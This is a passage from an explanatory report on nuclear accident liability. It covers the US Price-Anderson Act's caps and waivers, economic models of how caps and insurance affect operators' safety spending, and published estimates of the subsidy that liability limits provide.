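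US nuclear suppliers may have to pay for accidents abroad. When the United States joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), Congress decided that suppliers, not taxpayers, would pay the country's contributions to the international fund. As of February 2025, the Energy Department was still working on the formula for dividing these contributions among suppliers. In return for contributing, the United States could receive up to about $57 million from the other members after a domestic accident, a small amount compared with the $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson.

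The Act does not impose strict liability directly. Instead, the NRC requires insurance policies and indemnity agreements to include a promise to give up certain defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radioactivity that meets the NRC's criteria. Anyone whom a victim sues then cannot argue:

- that no one was at fault, or that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm;
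- that it is immune as a charity or a public body;
- that the victim sued too late, if the victim sued within three years of when they knew, or could have known, of the injury and its cause.

The waivers apply only up to the cap, and they do not help a victim who caused the accident on purpose or took no reasonable steps to limit the damage.

Congress added these waivers in 1966. At first they covered only suits filed within ten years of the accident. Congress extended this limit to twenty years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988. In the last section's example, a woman exposed at five who develops cancer at forty would be too late to sue under the revised treaties. Under the US waiver, she would have three years to sue from when she could have known the cause. She would still have to prove that the radiation caused her cancer. The waivers don't apply to smaller releases, so after one of those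 she might also have to prove negligence.

Courts may not award punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, against anyone whose damages the government has to pay. In a draft, Hanson asks Congress to clarify whether the ban also covers a company that has an indemnity agreement when private money is enough to pay the claims. Operators of large reactors now rely almost entirely on private money, so if the ban does not cover them, a reckless operator could owe more than a careful one.

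### Energy Department contractors

The Energy Department must indemnify the companies and universities that run its nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, meaning it pays the damages they owe to the public, up to a limit that has been $16.6 billion since 2023. These contractors are not part of the retrospective premium plan. The limit for accidents abroad is $2 billion, up from $500 million before 2024.

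The government still indemnifies these contractors, as it once did power reactor operators, and on a much larger scale. The case for doing so is stronger than it was for the utilities, because the contractors do the government's work at its sites. If the department pays for the harm, the cost falls on the body that ordered the risky work.

The Department of Energy's contractors make the daily safety decisions but would pay little or nothing towards the public's losses from an accident. The Act therefore relies on other penalties. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations. For nonprofit contractors, the fines cannot exceed the management fee they earn under the contract. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity itself supports safe practices and that no adequate alternative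 exists. The first claim is hard to accept, since being spared the cost of an accident gives a contractor no reason to prevent one. Any effect on safety would have to come from the fines and the department's power to choose its contractors.

### Small reactors

Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity are exempt from the retrospective premium plan. Their operators must hold between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance. The amount is $185 per kilowatt of heat the reactor produces, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the nearby population. A reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat in a thinly populated area, where the factor is 1, would need $46.25 million. The government would cover the next $500 million, and liability would be capped at about $546 million.

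The 1957 design still applies to reactors under the size threshold, and Congress has never adjusted its $560 million maximum for inflation. The operators of these reactors also don't pay towards accidents elsewhere. Several new designs fall under the threshold. X-energy's planned reactor in Texas would generate 80 megawatts and Oklo's in Idaho 75, according to the Congressional Research Service, while TerraPower's in Wyoming, at 345 megawatts, would be subject to the full rules.

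The Act also counts two or more mid-sized reactors at one site as a single reactor if each generates between 100 and 300 megawatts and they total no more than 1,300. The operator of six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million after an accident, instead of $995.6 million. The two 340-megawatt reactors Holtec plans in Michigan would require two premiums, but only one if each were 40 megawatts smaller.

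Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so it is reasonable to ask less of them. But the retrospective premium mostly pays for accidents at other sites, so a discount on it does not reflect how much damage small reactors could do. If they replaced large reactors, the pool would also shrink, and taxpayers would again bear some of the risk they had shed by 1982. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied higher cover for reactors under 100 megawatts. In 2026 it also proposed a faster licensing system for very small reactors that would amend its liability rules.

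### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

*Duke Power* is still the leading decision on the Act. The district court in that case had objected that the cap made a few citizens bear the cost. It had also found that the sum had no rational relation to the damage an accident could do, that the cap encouraged operators to be irresponsible about safety, and that victims received nothing adequate in exchange for the right to sue for their full losses.

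The Supreme Court treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation, which is unconstitutional only if it is arbitrary or irrational, and rejected each point:

- Congress could reasonably set the cap at $560 million, because experts thought a larger accident extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened.
- The cap did not weaken the NRC's licensing rules, and an operator would still risk its plant and possibly bankruptcy.
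- Victims got a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, since they had a guaranteed fund and did not need to prove fault.

The first answer is weaker as economics than as law. If an accident above the cap is very unlikely, covering it should also be cheap, so the same fact could support a higher cap. But the Court had to decide only whether Congress could rationally have chosen $560 million, not whether that was the best figure. The second answer is a claim about how companies behave, on which the Court had little evidence in 1978. The third depends on Congress keeping its promise, because a $560 million fund alone would have been a poor substitute to someone who recovered only a small fraction of a large loss.

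### The arguments for repeal and renewal

The case for repeal rests mainly on the subsidy, whose size economists have tried to estimate in dollars. Among supporters of renewal, Hanson writes in a draft that the Act has met its aims "at a negligible cost to the public", and the American Nuclear Society, the profession's association, argues in *Position Statement #54* that a single federal court speeds up payment. But the cost has been low because no US accident has gone beyond the first layer of coverage, so the record is poor evidence of what a severe accident would cost the public. Hanson accepts that a rare, severe accident could exceed the available money.

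The industry still argues, as it did in the 1950s, that nobody will build new reactors without this protection, but the evidence is inconclusive. The NRC's power to cover new reactors lapsed from the end of 2003 until August 2005, but Congress restored it in the same law that gave new plants tax credits and loan guarantees. Companies had announced up to 30 reactors by late 2008, and they put most of them on hold when gas prices fell. The cap was not enough to get most of them built, and because so many other incentives changed at once, it's impossible to say whether companies would have gone ahead without it.

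The Act's parts are separable, although both sides tend to treat it as one package. Congress could abolish the cap and keep the compulsory insurance, the retrospective premiums and the waivers. Victims would then have the same guaranteed $16.3 billion plus a claim on the responsible company's remaining assets. The main objection is that investors might demand a higher return, or refuse to invest, if an accident could take all of the company's assets. That would be a real cost, but making investors bear the accident risk is roughly what internalization means.

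In 2024, Congress renewed the Act for forty years. The NRC had advised renewing it for only ten, mainly because new kinds of reactor were about to arrive, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reported. The NRC and the Energy Department do not have to report again on whether the Act is still needed until the end of 2061.

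## What economic models predict about care under a cap

In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a cap makes operators careless, partly because an operator would still risk losing its plant and possibly going bankrupt. In economists' models of this question, a firm chooses how much to spend on preventing accidents, and its choice depends mainly on how much of the loss it would bear itself.

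### How much a firm spends on safety

Suppose a reactor accident would do $200 billion of damage off the site, twice as much as in the first section's example. The operator already does what the regulator requires, and it can spend an extra x dollars a year on safety. The yearly chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. If L is the loss that the operator would bear after an accident, its expected cost each year is

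x + p(x)L

A firm that cares only about money picks the x that minimizes this sum. It keeps spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar. When L is the full $200 billion, the firm's sum is the same as society's, so its choice is also best for society.

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved the main results for a general version of this model. To get numbers out of it, we need a formula for p(x), and a convenient one is

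p(x) = p₀ · exp(−x/s)

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident with no extra spending, and s is a measure of how expensive safety is. Each additional s dollars a year cuts the chance by about 63%. The first dollar of extra spending saves p₀L/s dollars of expected loss. If that is less than one dollar, the firm spends nothing. Otherwise its best choice is

x = s · ln(p₀L/s)

and the chance of an accident is then s/L. The table uses p₀ = 1 in 1,000 a year and s = $10 million. These are illustrative figures, not estimates for any real reactor.

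| Loss the operator bears (L) | Saved by the first dollar | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of accident | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 | $30.0 million | 1 in 20,000 | $40 million |
| $16 billion | $1.60 | $4.7 million | 1 in 1,600 | $130 million |
| $0.5 billion | $0.05 | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |

The last column adds safety spending to the expected damage. The $16 billion is close to the US cap, and $0.5 billion is the insurance on one US site. An operator that loses at most $16 billion spends $25.3 million a year less on safety, while the expected damage rises by $115 million. The last dollar it spends on safety prevents one dollar of its own losses and $12.50 of damage.

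With these figures, an operator with less than $10 billion at stake spends nothing extra, but this cut-off comes from the formula. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, instead assumes that the first bit of care is extremely effective, so anyone with something to lose takes some care. Which assumption fits a reactor depends on whether any cheap safety measures remain once the operator has met the regulator's requirements. Under both assumptions, a firm with less to lose takes less care.

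### The operator's own plant

An operator also stands to lose its plant in an accident. Suppose the wrecked reactor and lost electricity sales would cost it another $10 billion, uninsured. An operator with a $16 billion cap then has $26 billion at stake. It spends $9.6 million a year on safety instead of $4.7 million, and the chance of an accident falls to 1 in 2,600. An operator that would pay for all of the damage as well as its plant would spend $30.4 million, and the chance would be 1 in 21,000. The risk of losing the plant therefore doubles the capped operator's safety spending but offsets only a small part of the reduction caused by the cap.

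US operators must carry property insurance, which can reduce this effect. Unless the premium depends on how safely they run the plant, the insured part of the loss no longer gives them a reason to take care.

The plant's value also gives the operator little reason to limit the damage once an accident has begun. If the reactor is already beyond repair and claims have passed the cap, the operator saves no money by stopping the release a day sooner.

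### Firms that cannot pay

If there were no cap but the company's total assets, including the plant, were worth $2 billion, the company would be judgment-proof. L would be only $2 billion, and the company would spend nothing extra on safety. Shavell's article takes its title from this problem.

Imposing or abolishing a $16 billion cap would not change this company's behaviour. A cap reduces care if it is lower than the firm's assets and has no effect otherwise, so it never makes a firm more careful by itself. On the environmental law blog Legal Planet, *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) calls possible insolvency "a poor reason to cap liability", and the model supports this on the question of care.

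Compulsory insurance can change the result. If the law made the company insure the full $16 billion, and the insurer based the premium on the company's safety, the company would spend $4.7 million a year on safety and pay a fair premium of $10 million. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only $2 million a year, and most of the premium would pay for damage that it would otherwise leave to victims. The law therefore has to require the insurance, and a cap can help only if insurers will not sell it without a fixed limit on the amount they cover.

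Another remedy is a negligence rule, under which a firm owes nothing if it took proper care. Suppose courts set proper care at $30.0 million a year. A firm with $75 billion in assets would spend that much, because spending less would cost it slightly more in total once its expected liability is included. Under strict liability the same firm would spend only $20.1 million. But firms with less than about $74 billion would still find it cheaper to be negligent, and the rule works only if courts can tell what proper care is. The drafters of the Paris Convention doubted that victims could prove negligence when the technology was so complex.

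Shavell's model counts only the assets a firm has now, but a bankrupt firm also loses its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who find that the threat of this loss can make a firm more careful than the model predicts, and even more careful than is efficient, if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If poor profits are the bigger danger, the firm takes even less care than the model predicts, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. A struggling utility and a prosperous one with the same assets may therefore respond differently to the same cap.

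### Insurance can also make firms less careful

An insured firm has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. In the example, if the insurer covers all $200 billion of damage and can adjust the premium to the operator's safety, the operator spends the ideal $30.0 million on care. If the insurer cannot observe the operator's safety, the operator pays the same premium whatever it does, so it spends nothing on care, and the fair premium is $200 million a year.

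Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. The utility might decide against more frequent inspections or better worker training if these would not lower its premium. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million at risk.

Paying a premium can also reduce care, even when insurance does not save a firm from ruin. In an example from Shavell's later article, someone with $200,000 in assets and $500,000 of cover causes $1 million of harm, and so loses everything with or without the policy. But if the policy cost, say, $30,000, the person had only $170,000 left to lose, and so a little less reason to be careful.

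A government could require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets instead. When insurers can observe care, Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may do better. An asset requirement keeps the firm's own money at stake, but it shuts out firms that could easily pay the expected cost of their accidents and yet couldn't pay for an actual one. In the ideal case above, the expected damage is $10 million a year, which many utilities could afford, but few if any have $200 billion in assets.

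### When insurers make firms safer

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can inspect a plant, refuse to cover it, set conditions, or pay for safety research. He argues that they can improve matters only if firms were already taking too little care, for instance because they could not pay for the damage. If a firm would bear the whole cost and judged the risk correctly, insurance could not make it any more careful than it should be. Where there is room for improvement, he finds that the result depends on these conditions:

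| | Insurers are more likely to reduce risk | Moral hazard is more likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its policyholders own | A government fund that charges everyone a flat rate |
| Policies | A few large ones, especially above about $100 million | Many small ones |
| Liability | Strict and clear, so only fewer accidents reduce claims | Open to argument, so lawyers are cheaper than engineers |
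| Timing of claims | Soon after the mistake | Decades later, when premiums can no longer respond |
| Competition | One insurer keeps the gains from its safety work | Rivals win over customers that another insurer made safer |

Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from case studies of other kinds of insurance, and the $100 million figure comes from Trout's conversations with people in the industry. Nuclear liability insurance meets many of the conditions because a specialist pool writes large policies for a few operators. But insurers struggle to price or prevent claims for cancers that appear decades after an accident.

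The size of the policy also limits the insurer's financial interest in safety. Suppose inspections could halve a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of an accident that would cause $200 billion in damage. An insurer that covers $500 million would save $250,000 a year in expected claims, while society would save $100 million a year in expected damage. If the inspections cost $1 million a year, even an insurer with excellent expertise would not recover the cost through lower claims.

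Insurers can also correct a company's misjudgment of the risk. Suppose an operator would bear the full $200 billion, but its managers think an accident is one-tenth as likely as it is. They spend $6.9 million a year on safety instead of $30.0 million, and the true chance of an accident is 1 in 2,000. An insurer with a better estimate would charge a premium that reflected the actual risk. Trout considers overconfidence and competition larger problems than insolvency among AI developers, reversing his earlier view. However, insurers may not have a better estimate. He finds that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well but were surprised by risks nobody had thought to look for, such as the September 11 attacks.

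### Sharing the bill among all operators

The US system of retrospective premiums weakens each company's incentive to be careful. After a $200 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor would owe a premium of only $165.9 million. Even if the price of its $500 million insurance policy fully reflected its safety record, the owner would have only about $670 million at stake, and in the example it would spend nothing on extra safety. A company that owned all 95 reactors would have $16.3 billion at stake and would spend $4.9 million a year on extra safety at each one.

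| Arrangement for a $200 billion accident | Loss that depends on the firm's own care | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, $2 billion in assets, no insurance | $2 billion | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| $16 billion cap, fully insured, insurer sees care | $16 billion | $4.7 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| $16 billion cap, fully insured, insurer cannot see care | Nothing | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
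| One reactor in the US pool | $0.67 billion at most | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |

The table leaves out the operator's own plant, which would add to what the capped and pooled operators have at stake. For the owner of one reactor in the pool, the plant is a much larger loss than the amount in the table.

The economist Anthony Heyes writes that the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed liability for off-site damage from individual operators. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) goes further, arguing that the pool leaves no operator any incentive to consider the financial cost of hazards particular to its own plant, such as a dangerous location. This is too strong, since the operator still has to consider its insurance premium and the risk of losing its plant. But it is nearly right about the retrospective premium, which is the same for a reactor in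 a remote area as for one near a city.

A pool can avoid this problem by charging each reactor according to its risk. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, which studied the Act when it required only about $660 million of cover, Dubin and Rothwell found that higher retrospective premiums give owners more reason to install safety systems quickly, and that premiums based on each reactor's riskiness produce more safety than equal payments. In the example, if the pool charged every reactor in advance according to its accident risk, each owner would act as if it had the full $16 billion at stake. The pool would raise the same money for victims, but someone would have to measure each reactor's risk and defend the ratings against owners who disliked them.

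Members of a pool also have a reason to watch each other. If one reactor cut its risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,600, at a cost of $4.7 million a year, the other 94 would together save about $5.9 million a year in expected premiums. Each would save only about $62,000, so none would pay for the improvement alone, but they would all gain from a body that could hold every member to a common standard. American operators had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975, but Trout notes that they did not set up an effective body of this kind until after Three Mile Island.

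European operators aren't liable for each other's accidents, but their insurers often form national pools. *Economic models of compensation for damage caused by nuclear accidents*, a book chapter on the Paris and Vienna conventions, concludes that this system, which caps each operator's liability, compensates victims too little and makes operators bear too little of the risk they create.

### Whether to run the reactor at all

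A cap affects the scale of a firm's activity (how many reactors it builds and how long it runs them) as well as its care (how safely it runs each one). At the ideal level of care, a reactor in the example costs society $40 million a year in safety spending and expected damage, so it should run only if its electricity is worth at least $40 million a year more than it costs to produce. An operator with a $16 billion cap counts only $14.7 million, made up of $4.7 million in safety spending and $10 million in expected liability. It will therefore run a reactor whose electricity is worth $20 million a year more than it costs to produce, although that reactor should close even if it is run with ideal care.

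The two problems also make each other worse. A reactor worth $50 million a year should run if its operator takes full care. With the care that the operator takes under the cap, the reactor costs society $130 million a year, so closing it would be better.

Compulsory insurance for all of the damage would correct the operator's decision about whether to run the reactor, even if the insurer could not observe care. The premium would be $200 million a year, so the operator would close the plant. That is the right decision given how carelessly it would otherwise run the plant, but society loses a reactor that would have been worth having if run carefully.

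If the regulator could require exactly the right $30.0 million of safety spending, the remaining expected damage would be $10 million a year, of which an operator with a $16 billion cap would bear $0.8 million. The cap would be worth only $9.2 million a year to the operator and would do little harm beyond keeping a few marginal reactors open. This is probably the best economic argument for a cap, and it supports the Supreme Court's point that the NRC's licensing rules still applied. The argument depends on a regulator that knows which measures are worth their cost and enforces them. Shavell notes that regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise the rules.

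### Would a cap far above $200 billion matter?

Nuclear caps are so low that raising them would probably increase care in any version of the model, as long as operators or insurers could pay. But Trout (2024), who proposes capped strict liability for AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a cap "much greater than e.g. $200B" would probably only reduce their activity, without making them more careful. He considers safety investment against such extreme risks "likely inelastic", meaning that it hardly responds to higher liability.

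In the basic model, safety spending can respond weakly to liability while safety improves a great deal. Suppose the possible damage is $1 trillion, and the law raises the cap from $200 billion to the full amount for a firm that can pay it. Safety spending rises from $30.0 million to $46.1 million a year. Economists would call this response inelastic, because five times the liability produces only about 1.5 times the spending. But the chance of an accident falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, because the firm needs few extra dollars to cut an already small risk by a large proportion.

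Trout's prediction would hold if useful safety measures ran out. Suppose spending more than $30.0 million a year would not reduce the risk any further. With a $1 trillion cap, the firm still spends $30.0 million, but its expected liability rises from $10 million to $50 million a year. A product that brings in $60 million a year is then no longer worth selling. If the damage really would be $1 trillion, though, withdrawing the product is the right result, because the product costs society $80 million a year. Trout also argues for a cap on the grounds that AI may bring large benefits its developers cannot charge for, and that they need affordable premiums to provide them. That could justify supporting the industry, but a subsidy would provide support without reducing the developers' reason to be careful.

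Insolvency would produce only half of what he predicts. A company worth $200 billion would neither take more care nor reduce its activity if the cap rose to $1 trillion, since it has nothing more to lose.

If insurers could not observe care, compulsory insurance up to the cap could raise firms' premiums without rewarding them for being safer. But insurers could not sell enough cover for a very high cap. Trout estimates in his 2025 article that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion, a tenth of the cap he had discussed a year earlier. A law with such a cap would have to require insurance for only part of it and rely on the company's own assets for the rest. Germany likewise requires insurance for only part of its reactor operators' liability, which has no cap.

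A better argument for not worrying much about caps above $200 billion is that most of the gain comes from raising the cap to that level. If the damage would be $1 trillion, raising the cap from $16 billion to $200 billion lowers the yearly cost to society by about $550 million in the example. Raising it again to $1 trillion saves only another $24 million a year. That second saving is worth having if it costs nothing, and it would be larger if safety were more expensive or the accident more likely than the example assumes. Trout offers no evidence that safety spending stops responding to the cap at $200 billion, and there is little reason to expect it to stop at any particular sum in a young technology, where engineers are still discovering what makes a system safer.

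## Estimates of how much cost the caps leave out

The last section used invented figures for the damage from an accident and its probability, but researchers and government agencies have published estimates of both. Some estimates cover only the cost of an accident. Others give the yearly value of the risk that operators don't have to cover, which is the subsidy that critics of liability caps object to. Most estimates put this subsidy at a small percentage of the price of nuclear electricity, but a German study estimated it at many times the price.

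### What an accident in France would cost

In 2005 the electricity company EDF wanted to rank safety improvements to its reactors by value for money, according to IRSN (2014), the French nuclear safety institute. EDF multiplied the reduction in an accident's probability by the accident's cost, then divided by the price of the improvement. The institute therefore had to estimate what an accident would cost. If an improvement makes a major accident less likely by one in a million each year, its expected saving is €100,000 a year for an accident that would cost €100 billion, and €430,000 for one that would cost €430 billion. A regulator who believed the lower figure might reject a worthwhile improvement.

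*Massive radiological releases profoundly differ from controlled releases* (Pascucci-Cahen and Momal, 2012), by two of the institute's researchers, estimates the cost of two kinds of accident at a French reactor. In a severe accident, the core melts but the radioactivity escapes in a more or less controlled way, for example through filters. In a major accident, the radioactivity escapes in massive amounts.

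| Cost to France (€ billion) | Severe accident | Major accident |
|---|---|---|
| On the site | 6 | 8 |
| Health, farming and emergency measures | 9 | 53 |
| Contaminated land | 11 | 110 |
| Lost sales of clean food, tourism and other exports | 47 | 166 |
| Electricity production | 44 | 90 |
| Total, rounded | 120 | 430 |

About 3,500 people would have to leave their homes for good after the severe accident, and about 100,000 after the major one. The fourth row covers sales France would lose because buyers avoid its products, even uncontaminated ones. For the severe accident, the fifth row assumes that France would close its other reactors ten years early. These two rows make up 77% of the cost of the severe accident and 60% of the major one, and they depend on how consumers and politicians react. Pascucci-Cahen and Momal therefore give wide ranges, of €50 billion to €240 billion for the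 severe accident and about €170 billion to €950 billion for the major one. The estimates leave out losses in neighbouring countries, patients' suffering and wider disruption to the economy.

Even without a cap, an operator would probably not owe all of this. For example, the law is unlikely to make it pay for a government's decision to close other reactors. The next table therefore also shows the share of the health, farming, emergency and land costs alone. The last column converts the US total of $16.3 billion at about $1.10 to the euro.

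| Damage | Paris operator (€0.7 billion) | All Paris and Brussels money (€1.5 billion) | US industry (€15 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, radiation and land only: €20 billion | 3.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Severe, all costs: €120 billion | 0.6% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Major, radiation and land only: €163 billion | 0.4% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Major, all costs: €430 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

An operator with the lowest cap the Paris Convention allows would thus bear less than 4% of the damage even in the mildest of these cases. Welfens's *Atomstromkosten und -risiken*, a German analysis written after Fukushima, similarly finds that insurance in Germany and the United States covers between 0.1% and 10% of the damage from a very serious accident.

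The US figures also slightly overstate the coverage. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that reactor owners would pay their share over several years, which makes it worth less. At 5% interest, a premium of $165.9 million paid over seven years is worth about $138 million on the day of the accident. Earth Track also notes that the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima is more than 15 times the size of the US pool.

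A newspaper obtained a much higher French figure, €5,800 billion, from one of the institute's preliminary reports. According to Enerzine's *Coût d'un accident nucléaire en France*, the institute called the figure very unrealistic because it came from a crude calculation that erred on the high side, for a scenario that was already the worst in every respect.

### Estimating the subsidy from insurance premiums

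To value the subsidy, economists also need the odds of accidents that cost more than the cap. Since there have been too few of these to count, Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the odds from two facts. The first was the premium that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, which suggested an expected payout of $280,000 a year per reactor. The second was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate that an accident costing $10 billion or more had odds of 8 in 10 million a year. They then fitted a curve through both facts, in which the yearly chance of damage above q million dollars is

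1 / (1 + A·q^b)

The two facts are enough to solve for A and b, and the resulting curve gives the expected damage above any cap. Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor under the old $560 million cap, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found a mistake in Dubin and Rothwell's estimate. Insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that they paid only for accidents that cost less than $160 million in total. Part of the premium therefore covers large accidents, so smaller ones must be less common than Dubin and Rothwell thought. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million a year before 1988 and $2.3 million afterwards.

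Even the corrected figures look too high for the facts behind them. An expected payout of $280,000 means that a reactor's chance of an accident costing $160 million or more is at most 1 in 571 a year. For the uncovered cost to reach $13.3 million a year, these accidents would have to cost several billion dollars on average. At those odds, a country with about 100 reactors could expect one such accident every six years, but the largest payments so far are the $71 million for Three Mile Island. Solving the two conditions directly gives an A of about 13.7, a b of about 1.24, and an uncovered cost of less than $100,000 a year under either cap. Heyes and Liston-Heyes chose their curve by checking that the errors in the two conditions cancelled out when multiplied, and a curve can pass that test without fitting either condition well.

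The Canadian results have a similar problem. *Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, estimates that the subsidy under Canada's C$75 million cap is between C$0.67 million and C$208 million a year per reactor, depending on the assumed worst case. If the worst case is a C$10 billion accident with odds of one in a million, the subsidy is C$14.7 million. Making that accident ten times as likely raises the subsidy only to C$16.3 million, so the estimate depends much more on the shape of the curve than on the odds of a disaster.

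Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, apply the same method to France. They assume odds of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, a 19% chance that a melt leads to a major release, and damage of €10 billion to €100 billion from such a release. The estimated subsidy per reactor is €0.14 million to €3.3 million a year under the old French cap of €91 million, and €0.02 million to €2.8 million under the €700 million cap. Even the highest figure would add only about 1.6% to the cost of producing nuclear electricity, which was €0.03 per kilowatt-hour. Across the whole French fleet, that figure comes to about €190 million a year, or 11% of EDF's average annual profit at the time.

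Faure and Fiore conclude that EDF could afford to cover the whole risk. This undercuts the claim that the industry needs a cap to survive, because the subsidy is too small to be what keeps reactors running. The cap could still matter to investors who fear a single ruinous loss more than a slightly higher cost every year.

### Multiplying odds by damage

In *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), the US Congressional Budget Office used a more direct method. It took the odds of fatal accidents from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a study of a plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It concluded that an accident costing about $500 billion would happen three times in 100 million years, and that the cap, then about $10 billion, was worth about $600,000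 a year per reactor.

These two numbers do not match, since $500 billion times 3 in 100 million is $15,000 a year. The $600,000 figure may include other accidents above the cap, but the Congressional Budget Office does not explain the difference. Under its rule, an extra $6 million a year raises the cost of nuclear electricity by 1%, so a $600,000 subsidy is worth about 0.1%. The office allowed a tenfold margin for error when it described the effect as less than 1%, and it warned against treating the estimate as precise.

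### Saving up for a disaster

The German study was done by Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research company, and paid for by Germany's renewable energy federation, whose members compete with nuclear power. *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011) puts the average cost of a nuclear disaster at about €6,090 billion. German operators had to hold cover of €2.5 billion, or 0.04% of that. If insurers collected the full sum over 100 years, each plant would pay €19.5 billion a year, and nuclear electricity would cost €0.139 to €2.36 more per kilowatt-hour, an increase of roughly 5 to 80 times the French production cost. If they collected it over ten years, the increase would be €3.96 to €67.30 per kilowatt-hour.

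These premiums are what a plant would have to save each year if a disaster were certain to happen at the end of a set period, so they do not measure risk. Saving €19.5 billion a year at 2% interest produces €6,090 billion after 100 years. As an ordinary insurance premium, €19.5 billion would be fair only if each plant had a 1 in 312 chance of a disaster every year. Saving the same total over 1,000 years would take only about €306 a year, a figure that also appears in the study. The range of prices also seems to depend on whether all 17 of Germany's reactors share one fund or each has its own.

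If a plant had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a €6,090 billion disaster, the expected damage would be about €6 million a year, or less than €0.001 per kilowatt-hour. The extreme prices therefore come mostly from the method, although the damage figure is also about 14 times the French institute's estimate for a major accident.

| Study | Damage | Yearly odds | Uncovered cost per reactor a year |
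|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1988 cap | Over $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1988 cap | Over $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $500 billion | 3 in 100 million | $0.6 million |
| Faure and Fiore, €700 million cap | €10–100 billion | 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 5.3 million | €0.02–2.8 million |
| Günther and colleagues, 100 years | €6,090 billion | Not used for this figure | €19.5 billion |

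### Why the answers are so far apart

**The odds of the worst accidents.** Engineers estimate these odds by working through the ways a reactor can fail, so they can miss causes they don't think of. Faure and Fiore left out human error and natural disasters, arguing that nobody can assign them a probability. Two years later, a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. A paper for a panel of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission counts about 11,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) between Chernobyl and Fukushima, and argues that accidents must be considerably more likely than the models predicted. At odds of 1 in 11,000 per reactor-year, the Congressional Budget Office's $500 billion accident would have an expected cost of $45 million a year per reactor, adding about 7.5% to the cost of electricity.

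But one interval between two accidents is very weak evidence. If accidents happen at random, a gap of 11,000 reactor-years is compatible with odds from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 430,000 per reactor-year. The reactors also differed in design and location, so the average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular one.

**What counts as damage.** The French estimates for a major accident more than double when they include lost sales and electricity costs. Valuing land also takes judgment. Pascucci-Cahen and Momal treat land in the exclusion zone as lost capital and add nothing for people's attachment to their home region. For less contaminated areas, they use what Belarus spends on residents. Valuing deaths and injuries takes judgment too. If the Congressional Budget Office had valued them at twice as much, its estimate of that part of the damage would have doubled.

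**Discounting.** Economists give less weight to later costs because money set aside now earns interest. At 2% interest, a €1 billion claim for cancers that appear in thirty years counts as €550 million today. At 5%, it counts as €230 million. In the German study, the length of the saving period has an even larger effect. Shortening it from 100 years to ten multiplies the yearly payment by 28.

**Risk aversion.** People often pay more to avoid a disaster than its expected cost, which is why they buy insurance. *The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, puts the uninsured risk at several million euros a year per plant, and dozens of times higher after allowing for risk aversion. Faure and Fiore add only 5% or 10% for risk aversion.

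If the world's 442 reactors each paid $600,000 a year into a fund, it would take nearly 1,900 years to collect $500 billion, ignoring interest. Fair premiums can therefore pay victims only if an insurer already has the money. In a presentation to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013), insurers said this is difficult because there are few plants to insure, accidents are rare, and one event can lead to a great many claims at once.

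An insurer that holds capital against such a loss has to pay investors for risking it. Suppose they want 2% a year on $500 billion, on top of ordinary interest, and each reactor produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The cost is then $10 billion a year, and the price depends on how many reactors share it:

- 442 reactors: about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour
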